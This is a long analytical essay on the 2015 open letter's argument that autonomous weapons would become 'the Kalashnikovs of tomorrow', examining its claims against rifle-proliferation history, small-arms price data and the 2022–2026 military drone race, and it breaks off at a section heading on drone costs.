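# The "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" argument for banning autonomous weapons

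## The 2015 letter and the five claims in its argument

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, and campaigners have pressed them to agree on a ban. One reason campaigners give is that if major armies build these weapons, the weapons will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", as cheap and common as the Soviet-designed assault rifle that soldiers and insurgents carry across much of the world, and so within reach of terrorists and warlords. The phrase comes from an open letter that AI and robotics researchers published in July 2015. Governments have not yet written a ban into law. On 21 November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite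 lack of binding treaty* (2026), the CCW's members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

### Origin and signatures

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced the letter on 28 July 2015 in Buenos Aires, at the opening of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The launch press release, *World's leading AI and Robotics researchers join forces to call for ban* (Robohub, 2015), lists Russell among the drafters. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology, helped to organise the letter, according to its co-founder Max Tegmark in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). The institute also hosts the text and verifies signatures.

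Counts from the first days differ because people were still signing. The press release gave over 1,000 AI and robotics researchers and nearly 1,000 other experts, while the Associated Press (2015) reported 700 researchers and more than 600 others. A day later Tegmark put the two groups at over 1,700 and over 11,000. By 15 January 2016, 3,037 researchers had signed, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015), which the campaign updated after the launch. Russell later counted 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 others. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives a total of 34,378.

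Newspapers focused on the signatories Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* called the letter "breezy" and gave little weight to the celebrity signatures, but considered it important that nearly every major figure in AI had signed. These included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning who had told the article's writer that fear-mongering about AI harmed their field.

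### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The signatories wrote of weapons that "select and engage targets without human intervention", where "engage" means attack. Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet criteria set in advance. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, for which people choose the particular targets. A cruise missile may steer itself a long way, but a person chose the place it will hit, whereas whoever launches the quadcopter chooses only a description and the machine finds the people who fit it.

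Russell explained this to diplomats using a chess program. The programmer writes the program and starts it, and it then chooses its moves in positions nobody has seen before. It doesn't need consciousness or malice to do this.

Official definitions are close to the letter's. Since 2012, the US Defense Department has defined an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023). Delegates to the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts provisionally agreed on a similar definition, a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no operator intervening in those tasks (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). They added that a system still qualifies when a human sets the parameters of the target. A United Nations transcript from September 2026 records a further clarification that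 a system choosing its own targets within a category or class also qualifies. The quadcopter described in the 2015 letter therefore fits the definition now under discussion.

The letter's closing request is narrower than its definition of autonomous weapons. The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" but explained neither qualifier. Campaigners had used "meaningful human control" since 2013 without agreeing on what it meant. Heather Roff, a political scientist who was then trying to define the term, told Popular Science, "we all like the way it sounds, but what does it mean?" One of her hard cases was the Phalanx, a naval gun that can scan for incoming missiles and fire on its own. The word "offensive" presumably exempts it from the ban. Russell has since left antimissile systems out of his case for a different reason, which is that their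 targets are not human.

The definition also depends on how a weapon behaves after launch, which outsiders cannot easily inspect. Ryan Gariepy, chief technology officer of the robot maker Clearpath, supports a ban, but when IEEE Spectrum interviewed him in 2017 for *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he could not name a feature that makes a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous and is also simple for a third party to audit.

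### The key paragraph

The argument takes up one paragraph of the letter, which is 437 words long by Popular Science's count. The signatories first set aside other debates, noting that replacing soldiers with machines spares the owner casualties but lowers the threshold for going to battle. The more important question, they wrote, was whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. This wording presupposes that the race had not begun in 2015.

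The signatories then predicted that if any major military power "pushes ahead" with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable", and its "obvious" endpoint would be that autonomous weapons become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They reasoned that, unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no "costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials", so all significant military powers would be able to mass-produce them cheaply. It would then only be "a matter of time" before the weapons appeared on the black market and in the hands of terrorists, dictators who want to control their people, and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. The signatories called the weapons "ideal" for assassinations, destabilising nations, subduing populations and killing a particular ethnic group.

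From these claims, the letter concludes that a military AI race "would not be beneficial for humanity", and adds that AI could make battlefields safer without new tools for killing. The paragraph containing this argument does not mention a ban, which the letter proposes in its last sentence as the way to prevent the race.

Laid out as steps, the argument has five claims:

1. The race claim: if one major military power pushes ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race is virtually inevitable.
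2. The price claim: the race will make autonomous weapons cheap and mass-produced, because they need no rare materials.
3. The spread claim: weapons mass-produced for states will reach the black market and armed groups.
4. The harm claim: in those hands they will serve assassination, repression and ethnic killing.
5. The remedy claim: a ban on offensive autonomous weapons would prevent this outcome, or much of it.

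The race claim is a forecast of how governments will react to one another, but the signatories did not explain why they would react that way. Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch offered an explanation later that year in Communications of the ACM. He argued that once one nation has the weapons, others may feel they have to follow, to defend themselves and to avoid falling behind. This is a much weaker claim than the letter's "virtually inevitable".

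The signatories gave a cause only for the price claim. That cause concerns materials, which are as easy to obtain without an arms race as with one. The race presumably adds factories and production volume, but the signatories did not state that step.

The spread claim gives no date, so no number of years without such spread could refute it. It also covers two kinds of recipient, armed groups and dictators. An armed group, which UN papers often call a "non-state actor", is an organised armed body that is not part of a state, such as an insurgency, a terrorist group or a cartel. Terrorists and most warlords fit that description. They can get weapons made for armies only if the weapons leak out of state factories and stockpiles by sale, gift, theft or capture. A dictator already heads a state, so he can order the weapons from his own industry or buy them from an ally without using a black market.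 Evidence about leakage therefore bears on only part of what the signatories feared. A dictator's purchases raise a different problem, governments arming themselves against their own citizens.

In the harm claim, the signatories moved from predicting what would happen to judging what the weapons are suited for. Calling a weapon "ideal" for ethnic killing describes what it could do but does not show that people will use it that way. The signatories gave no reason for this judgement, but Russell later did. Because nobody has to supervise each weapon, a few people could send out a great many at once, programmed to kill, for example, every male in a city between the ages of 12 and 60.

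The remedy claim combines a recommendation with a causal claim about what a treaty would achieve. The letter gives almost no argument for it. The signatories did not explain why states would keep to a ban, how anyone would check, or how a ban would affect groups that sign no treaties. The closest they came was saying that chemists and biologists had backed agreements that "successfully prohibited" chemical and biological weapons, but they said this in a passage about reputation, in which AI researchers "do not want others to tarnish their field". A 437-word letter can't be expected to include a theory of treaty compliance, but the gap is in its central recommendation, and later defenders have had to fill it.

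### Two other arguments for a ban

Readers often run the Kalashnikov argument together with two older objections to autonomous weapons, neither of which appears in the letter.

One objection to autonomous weapons is that machines should not decide to kill. Goose wrote that handing over life-and-death decisions would cross "a fundamental moral and ethical line", and that compassion is a key check on killing. He invoked the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that appeals to "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. This objection doesn't depend on how cheap or widespread the weapons are. It applies even to a single, very expensive autonomous weapon used by the most scrupulous army, and has little relevance to a cheap drone that a terrorist steers by hand.

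The other objection is that the machines will misidentify civilians. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and Human Rights Watch gave the example of a robot that shoots children because they are playing with toy guns. This objection is about performance, so better technology could weaken it. American and British delegations at the CCW have argued the opposite, that automated target identification can be more precise than people and so reduce the risk to civilians.

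Better technology strengthens the Kalashnikov argument, because a weapon that reliably recognises the people it was programmed to find is more useful for ethnic cleansing than one that makes mistakes. Someone could accept every American and British assurance about accuracy and still find the 2015 forecast alarming.

Diplomatic papers still present such concerns side by side. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross first warned that weapons aimed at people would endanger civilians and surrendering fighters. It then added that non-state armed groups might acquire or modify such weapons, and that the weapons might be used for crime or terrorism.

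### Why Russell appealed to self-interest

Russell came to the subject through the humanitarian objections. In February 2013 Human Rights Watch wrote to ask for his support, warning that robots might target children playing with toy guns and would lack human compassion. He suggested starting with a professional code that would forbid computer scientists from designing algorithms that can decide to kill. He described what changed his approach in "Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons," a spring 2022 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

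In April 2015 the CCW invited Stuart Russell to Geneva as an AI expert to clarify what autonomy means, judge whether autonomous weapons were feasible and weigh the arguments for and against them. While preparing, he concluded that morality and honour would not sway the governments that mattered, especially since they distrusted each other's. He decided to appeal to national self-interest by describing what the weapons would become if development continued. He argued that removing the human operator allows a lethal unit to be far smaller and cheaper than a tank or a soldier with a gun. In what he called a speculative scenario, a shipping container could hold a million of them. Development would end in "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction", which no government should want its enemies to have. His precedent was President Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons in 1969,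 which Nixon made because he was convinced that they would ultimately make the United States less secure.

Russell also came to regard the debate over accidental targeting as a strategic mistake on both sides. The claim that autonomous weapons would protect civilians assumes that armies will use them much as they now use remotely piloted drones. If other parties use them more often and against other targets, civilian deaths could be far higher, no matter how accurately the weapons aim.

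Russell's talk in Geneva did not go as he had hoped. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked it, but the Americans and British did not. Russell suspected that they wanted to keep their military superiority over any enemy who would develop AI weapons. The open letter followed three months later, after supporters of a treaty decided that they needed more than presentations.

That reception exposes a weak point in the appeal to self-interest, which persuades a government only if that government expects to lose more from the spread of the weapons than it gains from having them first. States with little chance of leading the race can easily choose a ban. A state that expects to lead has to believe both that its advantage will be short and that a ban would hold its rivals back, and the second belief repeats the remedy claim.

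### The difference a ban would make

The claims about an arms race, price, spread and harm all describe what would happen if a major power pushed ahead and there were no ban. Even if all four are true, the case for a ban still depends on how many fewer of these weapons would reach killers if a ban were in force.

Low prices alone don't show that a treaty would make that difference. If the weapons become cheap because armies order them by the hundred thousand, a treaty that stops the orders would keep them expensive. But they may instead become cheap because civilian firms already sell most of the parts and software, in which case an armed group could assemble them with or without a treaty. The fact that they need no rare materials, which makes the forecast so alarming, would then also be a reason to doubt that a ban would work, since much of the effectiveness of a ban on nuclear weapons comes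 from the scarcity of their materials.

On the day of the launch, Walsh conceded in The Conversation that a ban would not stop the technology or terrorists, and that "a few lines of code" would turn an autonomous car into a weapon. But he expected stigma and the consequences of a breach to keep conventional armies from using the weapons. He also expected a ban to constrain smaller groups. They would have to develop the weapons themselves, since nobody would be selling them, and armies would remain free to use defensive technology against them.

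His concession is in tension with his first constraint, because having to build a weapon oneself is a serious obstacle only if it takes more than a few lines of code. Mary-Anne Williams, an Australian roboticist who signed in 2015, told IEEE Spectrum two years later that state-sponsored killer robots remained "a terrifying prospect", but that enforcing a ban would be "highly problematic" and that destructive weapons were becoming do-it-yourself. She concluded that a ban could not be the only strategy.

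Walsh's position does not require a ban to stop everyone. The letter's argument would justify a treaty that left armed groups with some hundreds of unreliable home-made weapons instead of many thousands from factories. If a treaty instead restrained only the states that obeyed it and left armed groups as well supplied as before, its defenders would need other grounds, such as dignity or protecting civilians from armies.

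## The Kalashnikov comparison

The signatories' comparison of autonomous weapons to the Kalashnikov was a prediction about who would end up using them. Russell told a reporter in 2015 that the users would probably include fighters in civil wars, "the way Kalashnikovs are used now", according to Business Insider's *Here's the real reason researchers issued a dire warning about weapons*. Tegmark said in Motherboard's *Thousands of scientists say we need a global ban on autonomous weapons* that if any big military power went ahead, "everybody's going to have them", and that stopping them afterwards would be as difficult as stopping the trade in guns. The letter offers no other evidence that the weapons would spread, so its prediction depends heavily on how the rifle became so widespread and how closely an autonomous weapon resembles a rifle.

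### How the rifle became common

The rifle came out of a Soviet state contest. Soviet troops had captured a new German gun, the sturmgewehr, which fired automatically but used a short cartridge, so one soldier could carry the gun and a few hundred rounds. In late 1945 the Soviet military's Main Artillery Department asked its designers for a similar rifle. Two years later, the entry from Mikhail Kalashnikov, a senior sergeant working with a team of engineers, was still in the contest. C. J. Chivers (2011), on HistoryNet, explained why this kind of gun mattered outside armies. Early machine guns were expensive and heavy, often needed a crew and draft animals, and were sold almost exclusively to governments. One person could carry the new rifle, hide it under a blanket and learn to use it quickly.

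Chivers attributed the rifle's spread mostly to Soviet policy, rejecting the popular view that it spread because it was so well made. When Stalin died in 1953, a single plant in the Urals was making the AK-47. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, used weapons to win allies, first by shipping finished rifles and later by sharing the licences and specifications to make them. China began production in 1956, the Soviet Union shared the technology with North Korea by 1958, and Soviet aid equipped a plant in Egypt. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet bloc's military alliance, standardised its members' weapons after 1955, and subsidised factories opened in Bulgaria, East Germany, Hungary, Poland and Romania. Planners decided how many rifles these factories made, and the total far exceeded what the armies needed.

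Armed groups got the rifles through several forms of leakage. The Soviet Union gave large numbers to insurgents it favoured. The United States supplied AK-47s to Afghan rebels in the 1980s, and after 2001 it handed out tens of thousands more in Afghanistan and Iraq, many of which slipped out of government control. Idi Amin hoarded Kalashnikovs to control Uganda, but warlords and insurgents eventually took over his storehouses. Looters emptied government stores in Albania in 1997 and in Iraq after the invasion of 2003.

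Many manufacturers also copied the rifle without permission. *Global Development and Production of Self-loading Service Rifles* (Jenzen-Jones, 2017) reports that the Russian maker did not patent the design until 1997. By one estimate from Russian sources, about half of the AK-type rifles produced by 2009 were unlicensed. Russian sources put world output at around a million a year, of which Russia made only 10 to 12 per cent.

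Nobody knows exactly how many Kalashnikovs exist. Jenzen-Jones estimated that factories had made at least 76 million, more than 40 per cent of all self-loading rifles made for armies. He combined published production figures with rougher estimates, some based on the size of a country's armed forces, and called the total conservative. Other estimates published between 2003 and 2013 run from 50 million to 150 million, and Chivers estimated up to 100 million. All these figures are for rifles made, including those that have since broken or that governments have destroyed.

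### Why the AK and not the M16

On the day the letter appeared, Tom Simpson, a former Royal Marines Commando who teaches philosophy and public policy at Oxford, replied in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* (2015). He thought the Kalashnikov, rather than the American M16, had done so much of the killing in "nasty, small wars" because it was available, largely for geopolitical reasons. The Soviet Union armed the insurgents it favoured, and after its collapse Soviet weapons turned up in failed states and dictatorships.

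The production figures fit his account. Jenzen-Jones estimated that about 13 million rifles in the M16's family had been made, yet the M16 did not become the usual weapon of insurgents. Design played some part. The M16s that American troops carried in Vietnam jammed often, while the Kalashnikov became famous for working when dirty. But other assault rifles are almost as simple to handle and never became nearly as popular. Even the United States armed Afghan rebels with the Soviet-designed Kalashnikov.

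Simpson's point weakens the letter's claim that spread is only "a matter of time" once states mass-produce a weapon. Rifles spread furthest where a major producer chose to give them away and help others make them. The claim therefore also depends on the premise that at least one major producer of autonomous weapons will treat them as the Soviet Union treated rifles. The signatories did not argue for this premise, but it isn't far-fetched. Great powers still arm their proxies. One supplier was enough to make the Kalashnikov common, whatever Western governments did with their own rifles. Simpson saw this as a reason for the West not to bind itself unilaterally, and recommended arms control regimes instead.

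### What rifle prices show

If weapons leak from states to armed groups, they should be cheaper where the leaks are larger. Phillip Killicoat's *Weaponomics* (2007) was the first attempt to test this sort of idea statistically. His fullest account of the results is *What Price the Kalashnikov?* (2007), a chapter in the yearbook of the Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva.

Killicoat collected prices that non-government buyers paid or were quoted for a Kalashnikov between 1986 and 2005. More than half came from a Norwegian archive of documents on the illicit arms trade, and others from field researchers, US firearms officials and an investigative journalist. He divided the years into four five-year periods and ended up with 326 prices from 115 countries. They ranged from $12 to $6,000, and the average was $471 overall and $156 in Africa.

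He then used a simple model of supply and demand. Let P be the price of a rifle and Q the number traded. Demand grows with buyers' income (I) and their motivation to own a weapon (M). Supply shrinks as regulation (R) gets stronger and as other costs of supply (S), such as transport, rise:

Demand: Q = −a − bP + cI + dM

Supply: Q = e + fP − gR − hS

The letters a to h are constants. Setting demand equal to supply gives the market price:

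P = (cI + dM + gR + hS − a − e) / (b + f)

In Killicoat's model, the price should be higher where buyers are richer or want the guns more, and where smuggling is harder or more expensive. Killicoat had no figures for quantity, so he could estimate only the price equation, using measurable stand-ins for each factor. From this he could tell which factors push prices up or down, but he warned against reading much into the size of each effect.

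Obstacles to illegal trade did matter, since rifles cost more in countries whose governments were better at enforcing their rules. Killicoat had no data on how easily smugglers cross borders, so he compared African countries, whose borders are generally thought to be porous, with the rest of the world. A rifle in Africa was about $200 cheaper, even after he allowed for income, regulation and past wars. This is a crude measure, because it also reflects anything else that African countries have in common. Still, the result is some evidence that the spread of a mass-produced weapon can be slowed. It is less clear whether this applies to autonomous weapons, because customs officers can't stop a program sent over the internet the way they can stop a crate of rifles. Russell argued in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022) that once someone adapts the software of commercial drones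 for killing, "global dissemination is inevitable".

The finding that best supports the spread claim is that rifles were cheaper where neighbouring countries spent a larger share of their income on their armed forces. This held in all sixteen versions of the analysis. Killicoat suggested that this happens because governments secretly arm rebels in rival countries, and because weapons leak from official arsenals when soldiers sell them or rebels seize them. If he is right, an arms race between states lowers the price that armed groups pay. But a country's own military spending had no clear effect on its rifle prices, which is odd, because its own arsenals ought to leak as well. The spending figures also cover everything from salaries to warships, so we can't tell from them whether the weapons bought in an arms race are the ones that leaked.

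The collapse of the Soviet Union had less effect on Kalashnikov prices than most people believe. The average price was $402 in the five years before 1991 and $393 in the five years after, and Killicoat found no statistically significant effect of the collapse after controlling for other factors. He argued that dealers had already been reselling the rifles the superpowers gave their allies for decades, so the collapse did not release a sudden new supply. However, he had only one earlier period for comparison, with 45 prices. If the result is right, a weapon can reach armed groups in large numbers even while the state that makes it is strong and guards its arsenals well. Safer storage would then do little to prevent spread unless governments also stopped giving the weapons away.

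All this evidence is fairly weak. The model never explained more than 18 per cent of the variation in prices, and the Small Arms Survey (2013) later noted that most research on illicit arms prices had relied on second-hand data, often from media reports. *Illicit Small Arms Prices* (Marsh and McDougal, 2020) presents two new datasets, one built from individual sales, to allow better tests.

### Why a rifle lasts longer

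Killicoat found that rifles were also cheaper in countries with a history of bloody civil wars, because the weapons outlast the fighting. In his data, 92 per cent of the rifles were second-hand. Western troops in Afghanistan captured working Kalashnikovs from the 1950s, and fighters in Syria have used German sturmgewehrs from the Second World War, as Jenzen-Jones recorded. Poor cleaning ruins a Kalashnikov, but only after a long time. Each year's production therefore adds to a stock that armed groups can draw on for half a century.

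Autonomous weapons are unlikely to pile up in this way. Many of the designs that worry campaigners destroy themselves when they attack. Batteries lose capacity in storage, and target-recognition software can go out of date as the people it is meant to find learn to fool it. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has pointed out such countermeasures, and Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* mentions that carefully placed reflective tape already fools some programs. A crate of stolen rifles is as dangerous after ten years as on the day of the theft, but a crate of stolen autonomous weapons would probably be much less useful to a group without engineers to maintain them.

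Home-made weapons have similar problems. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that simple systems built from commercial parts pose the biggest risk of spreading to armed groups, but that they are often fragile and individually make little difference to a modern army. It adds that large numbers of them can still cause trouble for Western forces.

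These limits matter less for the people the letter was most concerned about. Unlike an army, villagers facing a warlord mostly can't develop countermeasures, so old software would keep working against them. A group with a steady supplier also doesn't need weapons that last. Software can be copied for free, whereas China needed Soviet specifications and a factory to make its first Kalashnikovs.

Audrey Kurth Cronin's *Power to the People* describes a shift from "closed" innovation, which militaries ran in the twentieth century, to "open" innovation driven by commerce. The Soviet government could decide whether to share its rifle, but no government has the same control over civilian drones and AI software, so an armed group may not need a state to supply it. That would make autonomous weapons easier to get than rifles once were.

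### A million rifles need a million soldiers

Russell thinks the comparison with the Kalashnikov understates the danger. In *Robots in war* (2016), he called a weapon scalable if its user can increase its impact simply by having more of it. Kalashnikovs are not scalable. A million of them can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need food, transport, doctors and commanders, "essentially a whole nation-state". A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to buy and program them. He therefore classed them with weapons of mass destruction and expected them to shift power from legitimate states towards terrorists and criminal organisations.

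In his later essay, Russell argued that nuclear weapons have an obvious threshold, which leaders know they are crossing. An attacker using a swarm could go from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without any single step that looks like a catastrophe, and would leave no radioactive crater. Russell (2022) credits others with first making this point about scale. He also thought that, although a self-driving car cannot be allowed mistakes, an army would be satisfied with a weapon that worked 80 per cent of the time, since it could send three instead of one.

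The logic is sound, but money would still limit how many weapons a few people could send out. Even if autonomous weapons became as cheap as the average rifle in Killicoat's data, a million of them would cost $471 million, not counting storage, transport and launch. Few warlords have that much, but a state does, and a very rich cartel or a state-backed group might.

The letter and Russell's later argument describe different dangers. The letter compares autonomous weapons to a rifle that is dangerous because it is everywhere and many small groups can afford it, while Russell warns of swarms that would concentrate the power of an army in a few hands. Cheap autonomous weapons could create both dangers, but the second requires someone to acquire enormous numbers of them. Russell seems to accept this. He told Breaking Defense that working prototypes were already possible and that the barrier was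 mass production, which he wanted a treaty to prevent.

### *Slaughterbots* and the reply

To show what he meant, Russell made a short film, *Slaughterbots*, with film-makers and the Future of Life Institute. It premiered at a CCW meeting in November 2017. In one storyline, the head of an arms company demonstrates a tiny quadcopter that finds and kills a person with an explosive charge. In the other, unknown attackers use the weapons against members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. Russell wrote that many of his AI colleagues thought the sales pitch was real, but the Russian ambassador angrily told him that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. The Future of Life Institute released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, in December 2021 as it pressed for a treaty.

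Scharre thought the film worked very well as propaganda and failed as an argument. His critique, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), came out a month after the premiere. According to Mind Matters (2018), which quotes it, he found four assumptions in the film:

- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- there is no effective defence against them;
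- governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

He considered these "questionable, at best", and some of them "completely fanciful". He later told Breaking Defense that jamming, high-powered microwaves, other drones, nets and ordinary bullets could work against small drones. He expected more defences to follow, because a bigger threat gives people more incentive to invest in stopping it.

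In a January 2018 reply, reposted in part in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), the film's makers called scalability "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy" and noted that manufacturers were already mass-producing the Switchblade, a small American drone for attacking people. This partly supports the first assumption, that governments will produce such weapons. The Switchblade's production shows that small lethal drones sell, but because an operator chooses the target, it doesn't show that armies want them as weapons of mass destruction.

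Some of Scharre's countermeasures are also weaker against autonomous weapons than against remotely piloted drones. Jamming works mainly by cutting the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a weapon that picks its own targets can operate without that link. Swope (2024), an analyst at a Washington think tank, argued that jamming in Ukraine is a reason for the US military to make its drones more autonomous. Nets, bullets and microwaves can stop a drone whether or not it has a radio link. They can protect a parliament or an airbase, but they probably couldn't cover every street in a city.

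Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that swarms would probably transform warfare over the next several decades. He said that people were remotely controlling most of the drones in Ukraine at the time, and that the drones didn't cooperate with one another. He and Russell disagree mostly about whether terrorists could do what armies had not yet done, and whether defences would have improved by the time they could.

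### Weighing the harm claim

The harm claim covers several uses, and Scharre's objections apply to some far more than to others.

Assassination is the easiest case for the signatories to make, because one weapon can be enough, without mass production or large-scale coordination. Someone has already tried to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with two exploding drones. But an attacker can also do this with a drone he steers himself. Autonomy would make the attack harder to jam and let the killer be far away when it happened, which is a real but limited advantage over existing methods.

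Scharre's reply is strongest on mass terrorist attacks against a rich country. Terrorists would need thousands of weapons, would have to launch them together before being caught, and would face a government with strong reason to build defences. Alex Leveringhaus, a political theorist, doubted in the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military* that small autonomous weapons are on a par with weapons of mass destruction, and remarked that people can abuse any weapon. His doubt is reasonable while nobody has shown that such a swarm works. But it does not answer most of the letter, because the harms the letter lists do not require casualties on that scale.

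The countermeasures help least against repression. A dictator who turns the weapons on his own people also controls the army, the airspace and the jammers. He normally depends on soldiers who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and Russell noted that machines are immune to "bribery or pleas for mercy". That immunity would be a large advantage to a ruler unsure of his troops. The danger seems serious, but the Kalashnikov's spread to insurgents is a poor guide to it, because a dictator needs no black market.

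Ethnic killing by a warlord falls between these cases. The victims would have few defences. Software that guesses ethnicity from appearance would make many mistakes, but someone bent on massacre might not care. However, warlords already kill with rifles and recruits. Chivers cites a United Nations count in which small arms were the main weapons in 46 of the 49 major conflicts of the 1990s. Autonomous weapons would make the most difference to a group that had money or a patron but too few people willing to kill.

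Killicoat found that lower rifle prices were associated with a higher risk of civil war, even after he allowed for other known causes. The effect was small. A 10 per cent rise in the world price would cut the risk of civil conflict by about 0.5 per cent. Cheap rifles did make wars somewhat easier to start, but would-be rebels still had to find people to carry them. If autonomous weapons removed that need, the rifle's record would be a poor guide to how much harm the new weapons could do.

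## The price claim: whether a military race is what makes autonomous weapons cheap

The signatories of the 2015 letter expected an arms race to make autonomous weapons cheap. Since 2022 several states have been racing to build small attack drones. Production figures and prices from that race are a first test of this expectation, though an imperfect one because people still steer most of the drones.

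### The race in small attack drones

Most of the weapons in this race are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers into a target while watching the camera feed. RUSI estimates that Ukraine built 3,000 to 5,000 drones of all kinds in 2022 and more than 2.2 million in 2024. Ihor Fedirko, who heads an association of Ukrainian arms makers, said in RBC-Ukraine's *Как FPV-дроны создали в Украине новую оборонную отрасль* that Ukraine's forces received 3 million FPV drones in 2025. He put the combined capacity of more than 160 companies at over 8 million a year. Published plans for 2026 range from 7 million, in Forsal.pl's *Zbudują 7 mln dronów w rok. Ukraina rzuca wyzwanie Amerykanom*, to 9 million, according to a serving soldier and former MP in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

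Russian figures are of a similar size but rest on weaker evidence. In Kommersant's *Мантуров*, Denis Manturov, the deputy prime minister in charge of the arms industry, said Russian firms could supply more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, as many as they made in a month in 2023. That would be about 5.5 million a year. Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry thinks Russia plans to make more than 7 million in 2026, 3 million more than in 2025. The first figure is a minister's claim about capacity and the second is an enemy's estimate, so neither shows how many drones reached the front.

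The United States joined later, with a Pentagon plan to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small one-way attack drones over two years (Lopez 2025, *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth justified it by saying, "We cannot be left behind." In September 2026 the Pentagon chose suppliers for a second batch of about 60,000 (Harper 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*), and it now aims for more than 200,000 by 2027. The first batch was late, and by late August suppliers had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on the programme's order-tracking website (Roblin 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*).

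States are racing, and Hegseth's reason is the fear of falling behind, which Stephen Goose also gave in 2015. But the race did not start with a major power pushing ahead in AI weapons, as the letter had predicted it would. Ukraine took up FPV drones in 2023 because it was short of artillery shells, according to its security council in *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026).

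Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think this could happen more generally. They judge it likely that smaller wars speed up military competition in AI by showing what new weapons can do and spreading the skills to use them. They base this judgement on case studies and do not estimate the size of the effect. If they are right, restraint by the major powers would make a race less likely, but smaller wars would remain one of its main triggers.

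### How much the software decides

The letter's forecast was about weapons that choose their own targets. An ordinary FPV drone does not, since a pilot flies it until impact. Makers have been adding software in stages. With "pixel locking", the pilot marks an object on the screen and the drone keeps steering towards it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. A person has still chosen the target, so this is not an autonomous weapon. Automatic target recognition goes further, because the software picks out things that look like a tank or a soldier. A drone with this software is an autonomous weapon only if it attacks what it recognises without a person's approval.

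The Pentagon's tender for its second batch falls between these stages. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026) required every drone to have a command link, and only trained soldiers could fly the drones in the final test. It also listed optional features that might set a drone apart from its competitors, including target recognition, control of several drones by one operator, and onboard logic that lets a drone continue its mission after losing its link. Whether a drone with the last feature is an autonomous weapon depends on whether the soldier had already chosen its target. Officials describe the planned fleet as "artificial intelligence-enabled", according to dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More*, but that term could apply in either case.

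Some larger Ukrainian drones seem to have gone further. LB.ua's *How is a drone's price calculated?* (2026) describes "mid-strike" drones, which fly several dozen to several hundred kilometres and can scan the terrain and identify targets on their own in the last stage of flight. If nobody approves the attack, they fit the letter's definition. But the evidence for particular models is thin. Fire Point, a Ukrainian manufacturer, says its FP-2 has AI-assisted guidance but gives no details. Its chief designer says the longer-range FP-1 can fly more than 1,200 kilometres without communications, but that shows only that the drone can navigate. If a person chose where it will strike, it resembles a cruise missile, which the letter excludes.

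Older systems raise the same difficulty. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) reviewed loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. The Israeli Harpy was finding and destroying radars by itself years before the war in Ukraine. By their account, at least 16 countries had such munitions, and Russia's Lancet tracks its targets using a small computer from the American chipmaker Nvidia. They also warned that governments and makers are often vague about whether anyone has used these weapons without human oversight.

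*Drones* (Tollast 2025), a RUSI paper based on interviews with 18 specialists, found that drones with automated targeting were increasingly common in Ukraine but still a small share of the total, because training the software is complex. In November 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups cited growing reports that armies are testing and deploying autonomous weapons. The race in autonomous drones is therefore at an earlier stage than the well-documented race in piloted drones, and much harder to see from outside.

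### What the drones cost

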